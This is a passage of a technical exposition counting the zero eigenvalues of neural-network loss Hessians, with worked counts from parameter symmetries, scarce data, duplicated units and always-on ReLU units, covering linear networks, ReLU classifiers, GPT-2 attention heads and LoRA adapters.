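For two linear layers with N inputs, h hidden units and C outputs, the generator belonging to an h × h matrix A is (AW₁, −W₂A). There are h² independent choices of A, but some may leave the weights where they are. That happens when AW₁ = 0 and W₂A = 0. The first condition makes the rows of A perpendicular to every column of W₁, which leaves h − r₁ dimensions for them, where r₁ is the rank of W₁. The second puts the columns of A in the kernel of W₂, which has h − r₂ dimensions, where r₂ is the rank of W₂. The matrices A that do nothing therefore form a space of dimension (h − r₁)(h − r₂), and the number of independent generators is

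h² − (h − r₁)(h − r₂).

In the two-weight network f = abx, h is 1. On the curve ab = 1, both ranks are 1, so the symmetry guarantees one zero eigenvalue. At the origin, both ranks are 0, so it guarantees none, and the Hessian at that saddle has no zero eigenvalues.

For weights of full rank, which random initialisation gives, r₁ = min(h, N) and r₂ = min(h, C). The correction is then (h − N)(h − C) if h exceeds both N and C, and zero otherwise. With N = h = 20 and C = 3, all 400 generators are independent, so at most 60 of the 460 eigenvalues are non-zero, one for each entry of the 3 × 20 matrix that the network computes. Kühn and Rosenow build 400 mutually perpendicular generators from the singular vectors of W₁ and W₂ and show that they span the entire kernel, so the lower bound is exact here.

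Widening the hidden layer to 30 gives 900 generators but only 690 weights, so the generators can't all be independent. Subtracting the correction, (30 − 20)(30 − 3) = 270, leaves 630 zero eigenvalues and, as before, 60 non-zero ones.

With the hidden layer narrowed to 10 units, the network has 230 weights and still computes a 3 × 20 matrix with 60 free entries, so there should be 170 zero eigenvalues. Inserting matrices between the layers accounts for only 10² = 100 of them, leaving 70 unexplained.

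A smaller case shows where the other 70 come from. Let N = 3, h = 2 and C = 1, with W₁ having rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and with W₂ = (1, 0). The output is the first input, and the second hidden unit contributes nothing because its outgoing weight is zero. Changing the second row of W₁ to (0, 1, t) therefore has no effect on the output, for any t. Replacing W₁ by MW₁ cannot make this change, because it only combines the existing rows, and both have a zero in the third column. So the Hessian has four zero eigenvalues from the orbit and a fifth from this direction, leaving 8 − 5 = 3 non-zero eigenvalues, one for each entry of the 1 × 3 matrix W₂W₁.

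In general, these extra directions add to W₁ a matrix whose columns W₂ maps to zero and whose rows lie outside the row space of W₁. W₂ maps h − C dimensions of hidden activity to zero, and W₁ maps N − h dimensions of input to zero. So when N > h > C there are (N − h)(h − C) extra zero eigenvalues, which is 10 × 7 = 70 for the network with 10 hidden units. When C > h > N, the same holds with the layers exchanged.

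Adding αPK to W₁, where α is a scalar, K is any fixed h × N matrix and P projects onto the kernel of W₂, leaves the output unchanged because W₂P = 0. This is a continuous symmetry, but it is not linear in the weights because P depends on W₂, and it is smooth only where the rank of W₂ stays constant. The group of invertible h × h matrices, GL(h), does not produce the resulting zero eigenvalues, so whether they count as symmetry zeros depends on which symmetries one admits. Kühn and Rosenow include these directions when they count a network's architectural symmetries, so their totals can be much larger than the dimension of the GL(h) orbit.

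The counts below are for a minimum that fits the data, with N = 20, C = 3, full-rank weights, and inputs that vary in all 20 dimensions.

| Hidden width h | Weights | Zeros from the GL(h) orbit | Further zeros, (N − h)(h − C) | Non-zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 4 | 0 | 42 |
| 10 | 230 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 20 | 460 | 400 | 0 | 60 |
| 30 | 690 | 630 | 0 | 60 |

The narrowest network in the table has a bottleneck, a layer too narrow for the network to compute every 3 × 20 matrix. It can compute only those of rank 2 or less, each specified by 42 numbers. Counting generators gives the correct number of zeros, 4, which is the network's 46 weights minus these 42. Subtracting the 60 entries of a general 3 × 20 matrix instead would give a negative number.

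Biases and a softmax output both add zeros. Adding a vector u to the hidden biases shifts the outputs by W₂u, and subtracting W₂u from the output biases cancels the shift. For the network with h = 20, this symmetry adds 20 zeros, so the 23 new parameters add only 3 non-zero eigenvalues. With a softmax output and no biases, adding a constant to every entry of any of the 20 columns of W₂ leaves the predictions unchanged. This gives 20 more zeros and leaves only N(C − 1) = 40 non-zero eigenvalues.

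Convolutions have fewer continuous symmetries because their weights have to keep a repeating pattern. Kühn and Rosenow consider a one-dimensional convolution with a kernel of K weights, followed by a linear readout. If the input wraps around at its ends, exactly K continuous symmetry directions remain. With K = 11 and a readout of 190 weights, the network has 201 weights and computes a list of 190 numbers, and the difference agrees with 11 zeros. If the input doesn't wrap around, it needs 200 entries to fill the same hidden layer, and the network computes a list of 200 numbers. For generic weights, the only exact symmetry direction left rescales the kernel against the readout.

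### When training lowers the rank

Weight decay can leave weight matrices far from full rank. In the earlier network with N = h = 20 and C = 3, the weights at a stationary point of the penalised loss satisfy θ · φ' = 0 for every generator φ'. The generators are φ' = (AW₁, −W₂A) for arbitrary A, so W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. The 20 × 20 matrix W₁ therefore has the same rank as W₂, which is at most 3 because W₂ has only three rows.

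Rotations are the only matrix insertions that leave the penalty unchanged, and in 20 dimensions they form a group of dimension 20 × 19/2 = 190. If both ranks are 3, the two layers use the same three-dimensional part of the hidden space, and rotating the other 17 dimensions among themselves changes no weights. These rotations form the stabiliser, of dimension 17 × 16/2 = 136. The Hessian of the penalised loss therefore has 190 − 136 = 54 guaranteed zero eigenvalues, compared with 400 without weight decay.

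A direct calculation confirms this number. Three of the 54 directions rotate the used dimensions among themselves, and the other 51 rotate one of the 3 used dimensions into one of the 17 unused ones. The penalty gives the remaining directions in the unused part of the hidden space small positive curvature.

### Deeper linear networks

A linear network with more layers still computes a single C × N matrix. If the narrowest layer, counting the input and output layers, has width q, that matrix has rank at most q. It takes q(N + C − q) numbers to specify a C × N matrix of rank q. So at a stationary point where the product of the weight matrices has rank q, the Hessian has at most

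q(N + C − q)

non-zero eigenvalues, however many layers the network has. This is NC when no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. A network with widths 20–20–20–3 has 860 weights, at most 60 non-zero eigenvalues and at least 800 zeros, which are 400 for each hidden layer.

Adding up the generators of each hidden layer can overcount the zeros. The linear network with widths 1–2–2–1 has 8 weights and computes one number, so it has 7 zeros. Its two hidden layers contribute 2² = 4 generators each, for a total of 8, but one combination of these leaves all the weights unchanged. It consists of a change A at the first hidden layer, where AW₁ = 0 and W₃W₂A = 0, and the change W₂AW₂⁻¹ at the second, so that their effects on W₂ cancel. Kühn and Rosenow avoid the double counting by counting the zeros at each hidden layer as in a two-layer network, but using the bottleneck's width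 in place of the neighbouring layer's on the side facing the bottleneck.

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, had found the same formula without using symmetry. They write the Gauss–Newton matrix of a deep linear network as a product of three matrices. The middle one is built from the data, and the outer two are a matrix built from the weights and that matrix's transpose. They find that the product has rank q(r + C − q), where r is the rank of the input covariance (the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary) and q is the narrowest width, with r replacing N.

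The data can therefore add zero eigenvalues beyond those the symmetries guarantee. If the inputs to the 20–20–3 network vary in only 15 of their 20 dimensions, the number of non-zero eigenvalues drops from 60 to 45. Moving along the 15 additional null directions changes the function the network computes, but only on inputs that never occur in training.

Singh and colleagues checked the formulas by computing full Hessians and their singular values in 64-bit arithmetic. To make this feasible, they shrank images from three standard datasets, including CIFAR-10, to 64 inputs. In linear networks, the measured rank equalled the predicted rank for every width, depth and sample size they plotted. This is a strong test because rank is a whole number, so an error of even one would show.

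They also counted zeros away from a minimum, where the residual term R contributes. For a deep linear network with L weight matrices and hidden widths adding up to M, they found numerically that the Hessian at random initial weights has rank

2qM + q(r + C) − Lq²,

and proved an upper bound that is only slightly larger. For the 20–20–3 network this is 120 + 69 − 18 = 171, which leaves 289 zeros.

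The Hessian identity explains why 289 of the 400 generators remain null directions away from a stationary point. There, Hφ' = −(∂φ')ᵀ∇L, so a generator is a null direction only if the right-hand side is zero. Let Ω be the 3 × 20 matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of the product W₂W₁. For the generator belonging to A, the right-hand side is zero when W₂A = 0 and the rows of AW₁ are perpendicular to the rows of Ω. The first condition restricts the columns of A to a 17-dimensional space and the second does the same for its rows, which leaves 17 × 17 = 289 dimensions. As training reduces the errors, Ω shrinks and the other 111 generators become null directions too, so the rank of the Hessian falls from 171 to 60.

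### ReLU networks

With a ReLU between two linear layers, only the positive rescalings remain. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) shows that fully connected layers have one independent scaling factor for each hidden unit. Sigmoid and tanh units don't scale in this way. Zhao and colleagues note that tanh units do allow a sign flip, but this symmetry is discrete, so it guarantees no zero eigenvalues.

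Arjevani counts the zero eigenvalues for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of width h and biases throughout. The rescalings give 2h independent generators for generic weights, so the Hessian has at least 2h zero eigenvalues at every stationary point. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the minimum rises to 3h + 1. The additional h + 1 directions come from adding the same vector to both rows of the final layer, each of which has h weights and a bias.

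This example also shows that a group's dimension can be much larger than the number of independent directions in which it moves the parameters. The two-class loss ignores the average of the final layer's rows, so changing that average in any way, including ways that depend on the other parameters, leaves the loss unchanged. Arjevani gives a large group of such changes. For two inputs and h = 5, the network has 57 parameters, and this group together with the rescalings has dimension 358. But the average has only six entries and the rescalings add 10 directions, so the combined group can move the parameters in only 16 independent directions, which is 3h + 1. The stabiliser accounts for the other 342 dimensions.

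The h + 1 directions in the final layer are softmax shifts, so they are null even where the gradient is not zero. Arjevani proves this without the Hessian identity, for any network that ends in a fully connected layer with two outputs, at any point where the Hessian exists. In outline, the proof first adds the same vector to both rows of that layer to make them opposites, which does not change the Hessian. Swapping the rows and reversing their signs then leaves the parameters unchanged. This operation is a symmetry of the loss, so the Hessian has no cross terms between the directions the operation reverses and those it leaves unchanged. The reversed directions are exactly those that change both rows equally, and the loss is constant along all of them, so the Hessian maps them to zero.

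The argument from the Hessian identity also applies to more than two classes. There is one shift for each column of the last weight matrix and one for the biases, so a classifier whose last hidden layer has width h has h + 1 such zeros, regardless of the number of classes. These zeros don't depend on the activation either. Arjevani computed the spectrum of a small network with ReLU and then, at the same weights, with the smooth activation GELU. With GELU, the zeros that depend on ReLU disappear, and where the eigenvalues drop towards zero is consistent with the h + 1 that remain.

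The CIFAR-10 classifier of Kühn and Rosenow has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, ten classes and no biases, for a total of 3072 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 410,880 weights. The 256 hidden units give 256 rescalings, and the 128 columns of the last weight matrix give 128 softmax shifts. The generators are independent as long as every unit has non-zero outgoing weights that are not all equal, so the symmetries guarantee 384 zeros, fewer than one eigenvalue in a thousand.

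By Kühn and Rosenow's count, the same weights without the ReLUs would give 383,232 zeros from the architecture. Matrix insertions at the two hidden layers account for 2 × 128² = 32,768, and the softmax shifts for 128. The remaining 350,336 do not come from GL(h). They correspond to changes that add components to W₁ outside the 128-dimensional span of its rows, so that the ten outputs either stay the same or all shift equally. These changes have 3,072 − 128 = 2,944 dimensions on the input side and 128 − 9 = 119 on the hidden side, which gives 2,944 × 119 = 350,336. More than nine-tenths of the linear model's zeros therefore exist because the first layer has 3,072 inputs and the softmax output depends on only nine numbers.

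The ReLU breaks nearly all of these symmetries, but counting exact zeros doesn't measure how much curvature the broken directions acquire. In Singh and colleagues' experiments with tanh and ReLU networks, many eigenvalues that would be zero in a linear network are tiny instead, so the rank at machine precision is much higher than the linear formula predicts. But the number of large eigenvalues is still close to the predicted rank. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, keeping only the predicted number of eigenvectors reproduced the full Hessian with a relative error of 0.002%. This supports the formula as an estimate of how many eigenvalues matter, although far fewer are exactly zero than it predicts.

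For exact zeros in ReLU networks they have a separate, much weaker bound. If a network has one hidden layer with m active units and no biases, the rank of its Gauss–Newton matrix is at most

rm + mC − m.

If every hidden unit is active, meaning that it switches on for at least some inputs, and the inputs vary in all N dimensions, this bound on the Hessian's rank is the number of weights minus one for each hidden unit, the same number as the rescalings give. For deeper networks, Singh and colleagues report a similar bound only as a numerical finding. It subtracts one for each hidden unit and, if the inputs vary in fewer than N dimensions, also the number of first-layer weight directions that don't change the network's output on any of the inputs. When every hidden unit has non-zero outgoing weights, the rescaling generators are independent of those directions, which proves the bound.

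If a unit outputs zero on every training example (a dead unit), its rescaling generator still counts toward the guaranteed zero eigenvalues as long as its weights are not all zero. The Hessian also has further zeros, because small changes to any of the unit's weights have no effect on the training outputs. In the CIFAR-10 network, a dead unit in the first hidden layer would have 3,072 incoming and 128 outgoing weights, and so would produce 3,200 zeros, of which the symmetry guarantees one. The symmetry count falls only if all the unit's weights are zero, because rescaling then leaves them unchanged. Pruning sets the weights to zero, and weight decay drives them there in the long run because the gradient of the data loss with respect to a dead unit's weights is zero.

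In a convolutional network, a whole channel counts as one unit because it applies the same weights at every position in the image, so all positions must share one rescaling factor. The 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 4,224 channels and about 14.7 million weights in total, so rescaling the channels guarantees that about 0.03% of the eigenvalues are zero.

### Transformers

Transformers have larger continuous symmetries than ReLU networks because some weight matrices in an attention head are multiplied together with no activation function between them. A head multiplies each token's vector x by matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to get a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another's key, after a softmax, determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. An output matrix W_O then maps the weighted sum of values back to the model's width D.

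Suppose the queries, keys and values of an attention head all have k entries. With tokens as rows, the head depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q by W_QM and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible k × k matrix M. Similarly, inserting an invertible k × k matrix and its inverse between W_V and W_O leaves W_VW_O unchanged. Each of these two symmetries has k² generators, so each head has 2k².

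The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a head width of 64. Each head has 2 × 64² = 8,192 generators, so the 144 heads together have 1,179,648. The model has about 124 million parameters, so these symmetries guarantee that a little under 1% of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero at a stationary point.

The formula for linear networks also gives the count for one head. The queries and keys have 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 weights, which determine a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64. Specifying such a matrix takes 64 × (768 + 768 − 64) = 94,208 numbers, and the difference, 64² = 4,096, is the count. This is the bottleneck case, in which all the zeros come from GL(h).

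The symmetries guarantee a number of zero eigenvalues equal to about 4% of the attention weights, but only 1% of the whole model's parameters. The share is smaller for the whole model because the feed-forward layers, which have no rescaling symmetry since they use GELU, add about 57 million parameters, and the token and position embeddings add another 39 million.

Several papers have worked out which symmetries attention has, and they support this count. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that two settings of a multi-head attention module's weights compute the same function for all inputs exactly when the matrices described above, possibly combined with a reordering of the heads, turn one into the other. These matrices are therefore the only continuous freedom. The theorem requires that the head widths don't exceed the model width,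 that the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O have the largest rank the head width permits, and that no two heads share the same W_QW_Kᵀ. If two heads did share it, moving part of one head's output to the other would leave the sum unchanged, which would be an additional freedom. Random initialisation satisfies these conditions in practice.

For whole models, *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) finds the same group for standard attention and names GPT-2 among the models this result covers. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) lists the symmetries of all the weights in a language model. The continuous symmetries again consist of two matrix groups per head, and the rest are permutations, including permutations of the feed-forward units.

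*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) uses a smaller group, which allows any invertible matrix between values and outputs but only rotations and reflections between queries and keys. The rotations and reflections have dimension 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 per head instead of 4,096, which would reduce the total for GPT-2 to 880,128. But any invertible M leaves W_QW_Kᵀ unchanged, so 4,096 is the right number for counting null directions. The restriction makes sense for other purposes, such as preserving the lengths of queries and keys.

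Position encoding matters more. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the token embeddings before the first layer, so they don't restrict M. Many later models, including LLaMA and Qwen, use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. For these models, *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* gives a different query–key group.

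With rotary embeddings, M must commute with all the position rotations, or the attention scores will change. Rotary embeddings split the 64 dimensions of a head into 32 planes and rotate each plane at its own speed, so M can only rotate and scale each plane separately. That gives two free parameters per plane, or 64 per head, in addition to the 4,096 from the head's value and output matrices. A model with GPT-2's layers and heads but rotary embeddings would have 144 × (64 + 4,096) = 599,040 directions, about half as many as GPT-2.

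These totals cover only the weight matrices of the attention heads. GPT-2 also has biases on its queries, keys and values, which add two smaller families of symmetries. Adding a vector to a head's key bias raises all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. Adding a vector to a head's value bias shifts the head's output by a constant, because the attention weights sum to 1, and the output layer's bias can cancel this shift. Each family has 64 directions per head, or 9,216 in the whole model. Together they increase the total by less than 2%.

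The guaranteed zeros are easier to count in LoRA fine-tuning. In an adapter of rank r, any invertible r × r matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the two thin matrices U and V without changing their product. If only the adapters are trainable, each one guarantees r² zeros. For an adapter of rank 16 on a 768 × 768 matrix, that is 256 out of 24,576 parameters, or about 1%. The symmetry has r² independent generators if either U or V has full rank, because the formula h² − (h − r₁)(h − r₂), with h = r, equals r² when either r₁ or r₂ equals r. This includes the usual initialisation, where one matrix is zero and the other random.

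## Zero eigenvalues that no symmetry of the whole loss explains

Arjevani analyzes in detail a three-layer ReLU network with 20,301 parameters whose Hessian has 10,200 zero eigenvalues at a minimum. The network's symmetries account for only 200 of them. The other 10,000 come from directions along which the loss stays constant near that minimum but not everywhere. These directions can arise because there are too few training examples, because the network has more hidden units than it needs, or because some of its units behave linearly on every input.

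### Flat directions without a symmetry

At a minimum of the loss, every flat direction v is a null vector of the Hessian H, whether or not a symmetry generates it. The gradient is zero there, so vᵀHv = 0, as for a generator. If v = Σ cᵢuᵢ, where the uᵢ are orthonormal eigenvectors of H with eigenvalues λᵢ, then vᵀHv = Σ λᵢcᵢ². No eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, so this sum is zero only if cᵢ = 0 whenever λᵢ > 0. Therefore Hv = Σ λᵢcᵢuᵢ = 0.

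At a saddle, positive and negative terms can cancel, as they do for x² − y² along the line x = y. This also happens in the two-weight network, whose loss ½(ab − 1)² equals ½ everywhere on the line b = 0. The direction (1, 0) is therefore flat at the origin, but the Hessian there maps it to (0, −1), so it is not an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. The gradient at (a, 0) is (0, −a), so the origin is the only stationary point on the line.

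If the minima near θ* form a smooth surface and the loss curves upwards in every direction off it, one can always construct a continuous symmetry that moves the parameters along the surface, keeps the loss fixed everywhere and fades out further away. But constructing it requires knowing the surface in advance, so it doesn't explain the zero eigenvalues. The symmetries that do explain them are those one can write down from the architecture and the loss function alone. Arjevani mostly restricts these to transformations that are affine in the parameters (a linear map plus a shift), and calls flat directions outside their orbits transverse.

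### Too few training examples

The Gauss–Newton matrix G is an average of n terms JᵢᵀSᵢJᵢ, one for each training example. Each Jᵢ has C rows, so each term has rank at most C and G has rank at most nC. If the network has d parameters and nC is less than d, at least d − nC eigenvalues of G are zero at every θ. For softmax cross-entropy, C − 1 can replace C in these bounds, because Sᵢ maps any vector of equal entries to zero. The bounds also hold for the Hessian wherever the residual term vanishes, for example when the network fits every example exactly under squared loss.

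A single tanh unit, f = a·tanh(wx), has no continuous symmetry, but its Hessian can still have a zero eigenvalue. With half the mean squared error as the loss and one training example, with input 1 and target ½, the unit fits exactly at a = 1 and tanh(w) = ½. The derivatives of the output with respect to a and w are then ½ and ¾, so the Hessian has rows (¼, ⅜) and (⅜, 9/16). Its eigenvalues are 0.8125 and 0, and the null direction is (3, −2). The same weights also exactly fit a second example with input 2 and target 0.8. Adding that example changes the eigenvalues to about 0.97 and 0.015, which removes the zero but leaves little curvature in its place.

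Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved the general version for networks of any architecture with smooth activations, a single output, squared loss, distinct inputs and more parameters (d) than examples (n). The parameter settings with zero loss, if there are any, generically form a smooth surface of dimension d − n. At a point on this surface, the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and d − n zero eigenvalues. With C outputs, the numbers are nC and d − nC.

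The proof combines the n errors into one map from the parameters to lists of n numbers. The exact fits are the parameter settings that this map sends to the list of zeros. If the gradients of the n errors are linearly independent at every exact fit, each example removes one dimension, and the exact fits form a smooth surface of dimension d − n. By Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps, this independence holds for almost every list of values. If it fails for the list of zeros, an arbitrarily small change to the training labels restores it, which is what "generically" means here.

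The count d − nC can fail for particular labels. With target 0, the exact fits of the two-weight network satisfy ab = 0, which gives two crossing lines, and both eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero at the crossing. With target 0.01, the exact fits form a smooth hyperbola, and the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue at each point on it. The gap is much larger for the linear network with N = h = 20 and C = 3, given 100 examples that some linear map labels exactly. The count gives 460 − 300 = 160 zeros, but the Hessian has 400 because the gradients are far from independent. This doesn't contradict Cooper's theorem, because a small random change to the labels leaves no exact fit, and the theorem allows the surface to be empty.

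Cooper proves that exact fits exist when the network is fully connected, its last hidden layer has at least n units, and its activation is zero for negative inputs and smoothly increasing for positive ones. The construction projects all inputs onto a line along which they stay distinct and places one unit's threshold just before each projected point. Unit j is then active only for example j and the examples after it on the line, so the matrix of unit outputs is triangular and invertible, and one can solve for outgoing weights that fit the data exactly. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the last hidden layer would need at least 50,000 units. Much narrower networks often fit their training data too, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

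The CIFAR-10 classifier with 410,880 weights has ten classes, so the rank of G is at most 9n for n examples. With 10,000 images, at least 320,880 of its eigenvalues must be zero, compared with the 384 that symmetry guarantees. With all 50,000 images, 9n is 450,000, which is more than the number of weights, so the bound no longer guarantees any zero eigenvalues. Language models reach this point with fewer examples, because every predicted token counts as an example with one output for each vocabulary entry. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, so the bound stops guaranteeing zeros at about 2,500 predicted tokens.

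Arjevani objects to using the rank bound to explain measured spectra, as Sagun and colleagues did in 2018 for part of the near-zero bulk, for three reasons. The bulk persists when the examples far outnumber the parameters. It also persists in the expected loss, which doesn't depend on a finite sample. And large kernels appear at points where the residual term isn't negligible, so a bound on G alone can't explain them. The objection rules out scarce data as the general cause, but the bound remains valid wherever nC is below d.

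Adding examples therefore separates the two kinds of zero, because zeros from scarce data disappear as n grows while zeros from symmetry stay. The two counts also overlap, so adding them would count some zeros twice. At an exact fit, every symmetry generator already lies among the d − nC directions that the data leave free.

### Spare hidden units

Some flat directions survive any amount of data because the network has more hidden units than its function requires. Suppose that the right answer is always 2tanh(x), which one tanh unit can compute, and that the network has two:

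f(x) = a₁tanh(w₁x) + a₂tanh(w₂x).

In one family of exact solutions, both units have incoming weight 1 and the outgoing weights satisfy a₁ + a₂ = 2. Moving weight from a₁ to a₂ doesn't change the function there, so (0, 0, 1, −1) is a flat direction in the coordinates (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂). This move isn't a symmetry of the loss, because it changes the output when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3.

The duplicate unit produces a second null direction. If a₁ = a₂ = 1 and w₁ increases while w₂ decreases by the same small amount t, the first-order changes in the output cancel, so (1, −1, 0, 0) is also null. But the second-order changes add up to t²x²tanh''(x), where tanh'' is the second derivative, so the squared loss grows as t⁴. The Hessian therefore has two zero eigenvalues here, but only one corresponds to a flat direction.

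When the second unit's outgoing weight is zero, the other null direction is also flat, because the network's output doesn't depend on w₂. At an exact fit, a unit with N incoming weights and a zero outgoing weight gives N zero eigenvalues in this way.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, describe all the solutions that duplicating and silencing units create in two-layer networks. They cite earlier work on replicated units, including that of Fukumizu and Amari (2000). They start from the narrowest network that reaches zero loss and assume that its solution is unique up to reordering the units. If this network has r units, it has r! isolated solutions. Adding one unit joins them all into a single connected set made of flat pieces (points, lines or higher-dimensional planes). For example, going from three units to four turns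 six isolated points into a connected set of 60 pieces, 24 with a silenced unit and 36 with a duplicated one.

With a spare unit, a continuous path of constant loss can connect two solutions that differ only by swapping two units. The spare unit starts out silenced, so its incoming weights can move until they match those of unit 1 without affecting the output. Unit 1's outgoing weights can then shift gradually to the spare unit. Once unit 1 is silenced, its incoming weights can move to where the spare unit's began, which completes the swap. Permutations force no zero eigenvalues by themselves, but every part of this path follows a flat direction.

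Trained networks end up in such places, at least in a small test. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks of ten hidden units on data generated by a network of four units, using an activation for which they prove that no other exact solutions exist. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group with no net effect. The outgoing weights of 34 units had vanished, and another 54 units had formed pairs with equal incoming weights and cancelling outgoing ones.

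Duplicating units also creates zero eigenvalues where the loss is above its minimum. Take a stationary point of a network with r units and build a wider network with m units by copying some of them, splitting each outgoing weight vector a into parts βa whose factors β sum to 1. The gradient with respect to each copy's incoming weights is β times the original gradient, so it is zero. The resulting stationary points form a plane of dimension m − r, and the Hessian has at least m − r zero eigenvalues at each of them, including saddles. Silenced units don't produce such a family when errors remain, because the loss usually has a non-zero slope in their outgoing weights. For example, on the line b = 0 in the two-weight network, the hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero and changing its incoming weight doesn't change the loss, but that direction is not a null direction of the Hessian at the origin.

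All of these results need exact copies. Two units that are only similar give small eigenvalues instead, and the proofs don't establish how small. Şimşek and colleagues also leave out ReLU networks, which would require combining duplication with rescaling. The second null direction of a duplicated unit behaves differently in a ReLU network. The ReLU's second derivative is zero away from its kink, so moving the two copies' incoming weights in opposite directions leaves the training outputs exactly unchanged, as long as no unit switches on or off.

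### Units that are always on

The same absence of curvature can leave far more parameters free to vary, even when no two units are alike. Suppose the second hidden layer receives a single non-negative number p from the first. One unit computes max(0, 2p + 1), another computes max(0, p + 3), and the network adds their results. Both units are active for every p, so the output is always 3p + 4. Changing the weights 2 and 1 to 2 + t and 1 − t leaves the output at 3p + 4, as long as neither weight becomes negative. This change shifts incoming weight between units, unlike a rescaling, which changes one unit's incoming and outgoing weights together.

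Arjevani's Theorem 27 does this for a whole layer. The network has two hidden layers of width h, as many inputs as hidden units per layer, a single output and biases throughout:

f(x) = W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where σ is the ReLU. If all entries of W₂ and b₂ are positive, every second-layer unit is on for every input, because the first layer's outputs are never negative. The second σ then does nothing, and the output depends on W₂ only through the product W₃W₂. Any change to W₂ whose columns are all perpendicular to W₃ leaves the output alone. There are h columns with h − 1 free directions each, or h(h − 1) in total, and the biases add a few more. Together with the rescalings, these directions make up a kernel of the Gauss–Newton matrix with at least h(h + 2) dimensions.

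| Change that leaves the output the same to first order | Directions | For h = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| W₂, with every column perpendicular to W₃ | h(h − 1) | 9,900 |
| b₂, perpendicular to W₃ | h − 1 | 99 |
| b₂ along W₃, with b₃ cancelling the shift | 1 | 1 |
| Rescalings of the 2h hidden units | 2h | 200 |
| Total | h(h + 2) | 10,200 |

The Hessian is harder to analyze because most points in this region aren't stationary, and a flat direction need not be null there. Arjevani's proof uses representation theory, the study of how groups act on vector spaces, but a shorter argument gives the same number of zero eigenvalues. Let v be one of the h² − 1 directions in the first two rows of the table. The entry of Hv for a parameter θⱼ is the rate at which the slope of the loss along v changes as θⱼ moves. Moving W₁, b₁, W₂, b₂ or b₃ doesn't change this slope, since v stays flat. Only changing the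 direction of W₃ can, because v may then no longer be perpendicular to it. So Hv lies in the (h − 1)-dimensional space of changes to W₃ perpendicular to W₃. A linear map from h² − 1 dimensions into h − 1 has a null space of at least h(h − 1) dimensions. With h = 100, that gives at least 9,900 zero eigenvalues out of 20,301, whatever the gradient and the data.

At a stationary point where W₃ isn't zero, the count rises to the full 10,200. The gradient with respect to W₂ and b₂ vanishes there, so the derivatives of the score with respect to the output average to zero, both unweighted and weighted by any first-layer output. The gradient with respect to W₃ therefore stays zero however W₂ and b₂ move along the flat directions, and every point reached is also stationary. This holds at saddles as well as minima.

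Arjevani applies the result to a regression problem with standard Gaussian inputs, where the target is the sum of the inputs' positive parts. One set of exact solutions has positive W₂ and b₂. At these solutions, the Hessian has h(h + 2) zero eigenvalues, and its other h² + h + 1 eigenvalues correspond to the independent ways the function can change to first order. For h = 100, these numbers are 10,200 and 10,101. Only 200 of the zeros correspond to orbit directions. The loss is the expected loss over infinitely many examples, so the zeros are not due to a lack of data.

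Random initial weights practically never make every entry of W₂ positive, but a weaker condition is enough for the argument. If only m of the second-layer units are on for every training input, trading their incoming weights and biases against one another gives (m − 1)(h + 1) directions that leave the training outputs unchanged. Arjevani also finds dead units in networks trained on the regression problem, and shows that the kernel still has h(h + 2) dimensions at exact solutions where some second-layer units are always off and the rest are always on.

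The zeros depend on the ReLU being exactly linear for positive inputs, which GELU is not. In the two-unit example with p = 1, the units receive 3 and 4, and with GELU the output is 6.9958. After a change of t = 0.5, both units receive 3.5 and the output is 6.9984. This small difference gives the loss some curvature in a direction where it had none with ReLU.

Arjevani compared the two activations in a two-class network with two inputs and h = 5. With ReLU, the always-on layer adds at least 20 zero eigenvalues to the 6 from softmax shifts that remain with GELU. The measured ReLU spectrum drops towards zero at a position consistent with the total of 26.

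ReLU networks can also show zero eigenvalues that come from how the Hessian is computed. For example, the average of max(0, X − w) over a standard Gaussian X has a second derivative with respect to w of about 0.4 at w = 0. But for any single value of X the function is piecewise linear in w, so automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute derivatives in software, gives a second derivative of exactly 0 for every sample and so for their average. It misses the curvature because the curvature comes from the kinks, and samples almost never fall exactly on one. Arjevani points out that the Hessians people usually compute for ReLU networks therefore need not approach the Hessian of the expected loss as the sample grows. In a network's loss, the missing term is multiplied by the error, so it disappears at an exact fit and matters most far from one.

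### A network whose zeros come mostly from symmetry

Orbit directions can also make up most of the kernel. Arjevani's example is a 12-parameter ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units, two outputs and no biases. It classifies points from two Gaussian clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The best classifier depends only on s = x₁ + x₂. One first-layer unit outputs max(0, s) and the other max(0, −s), so at most one is active for any input. The second-layer weight matrix W₂ has rows (1, −a) and (−c, 1), with a, c > 0.

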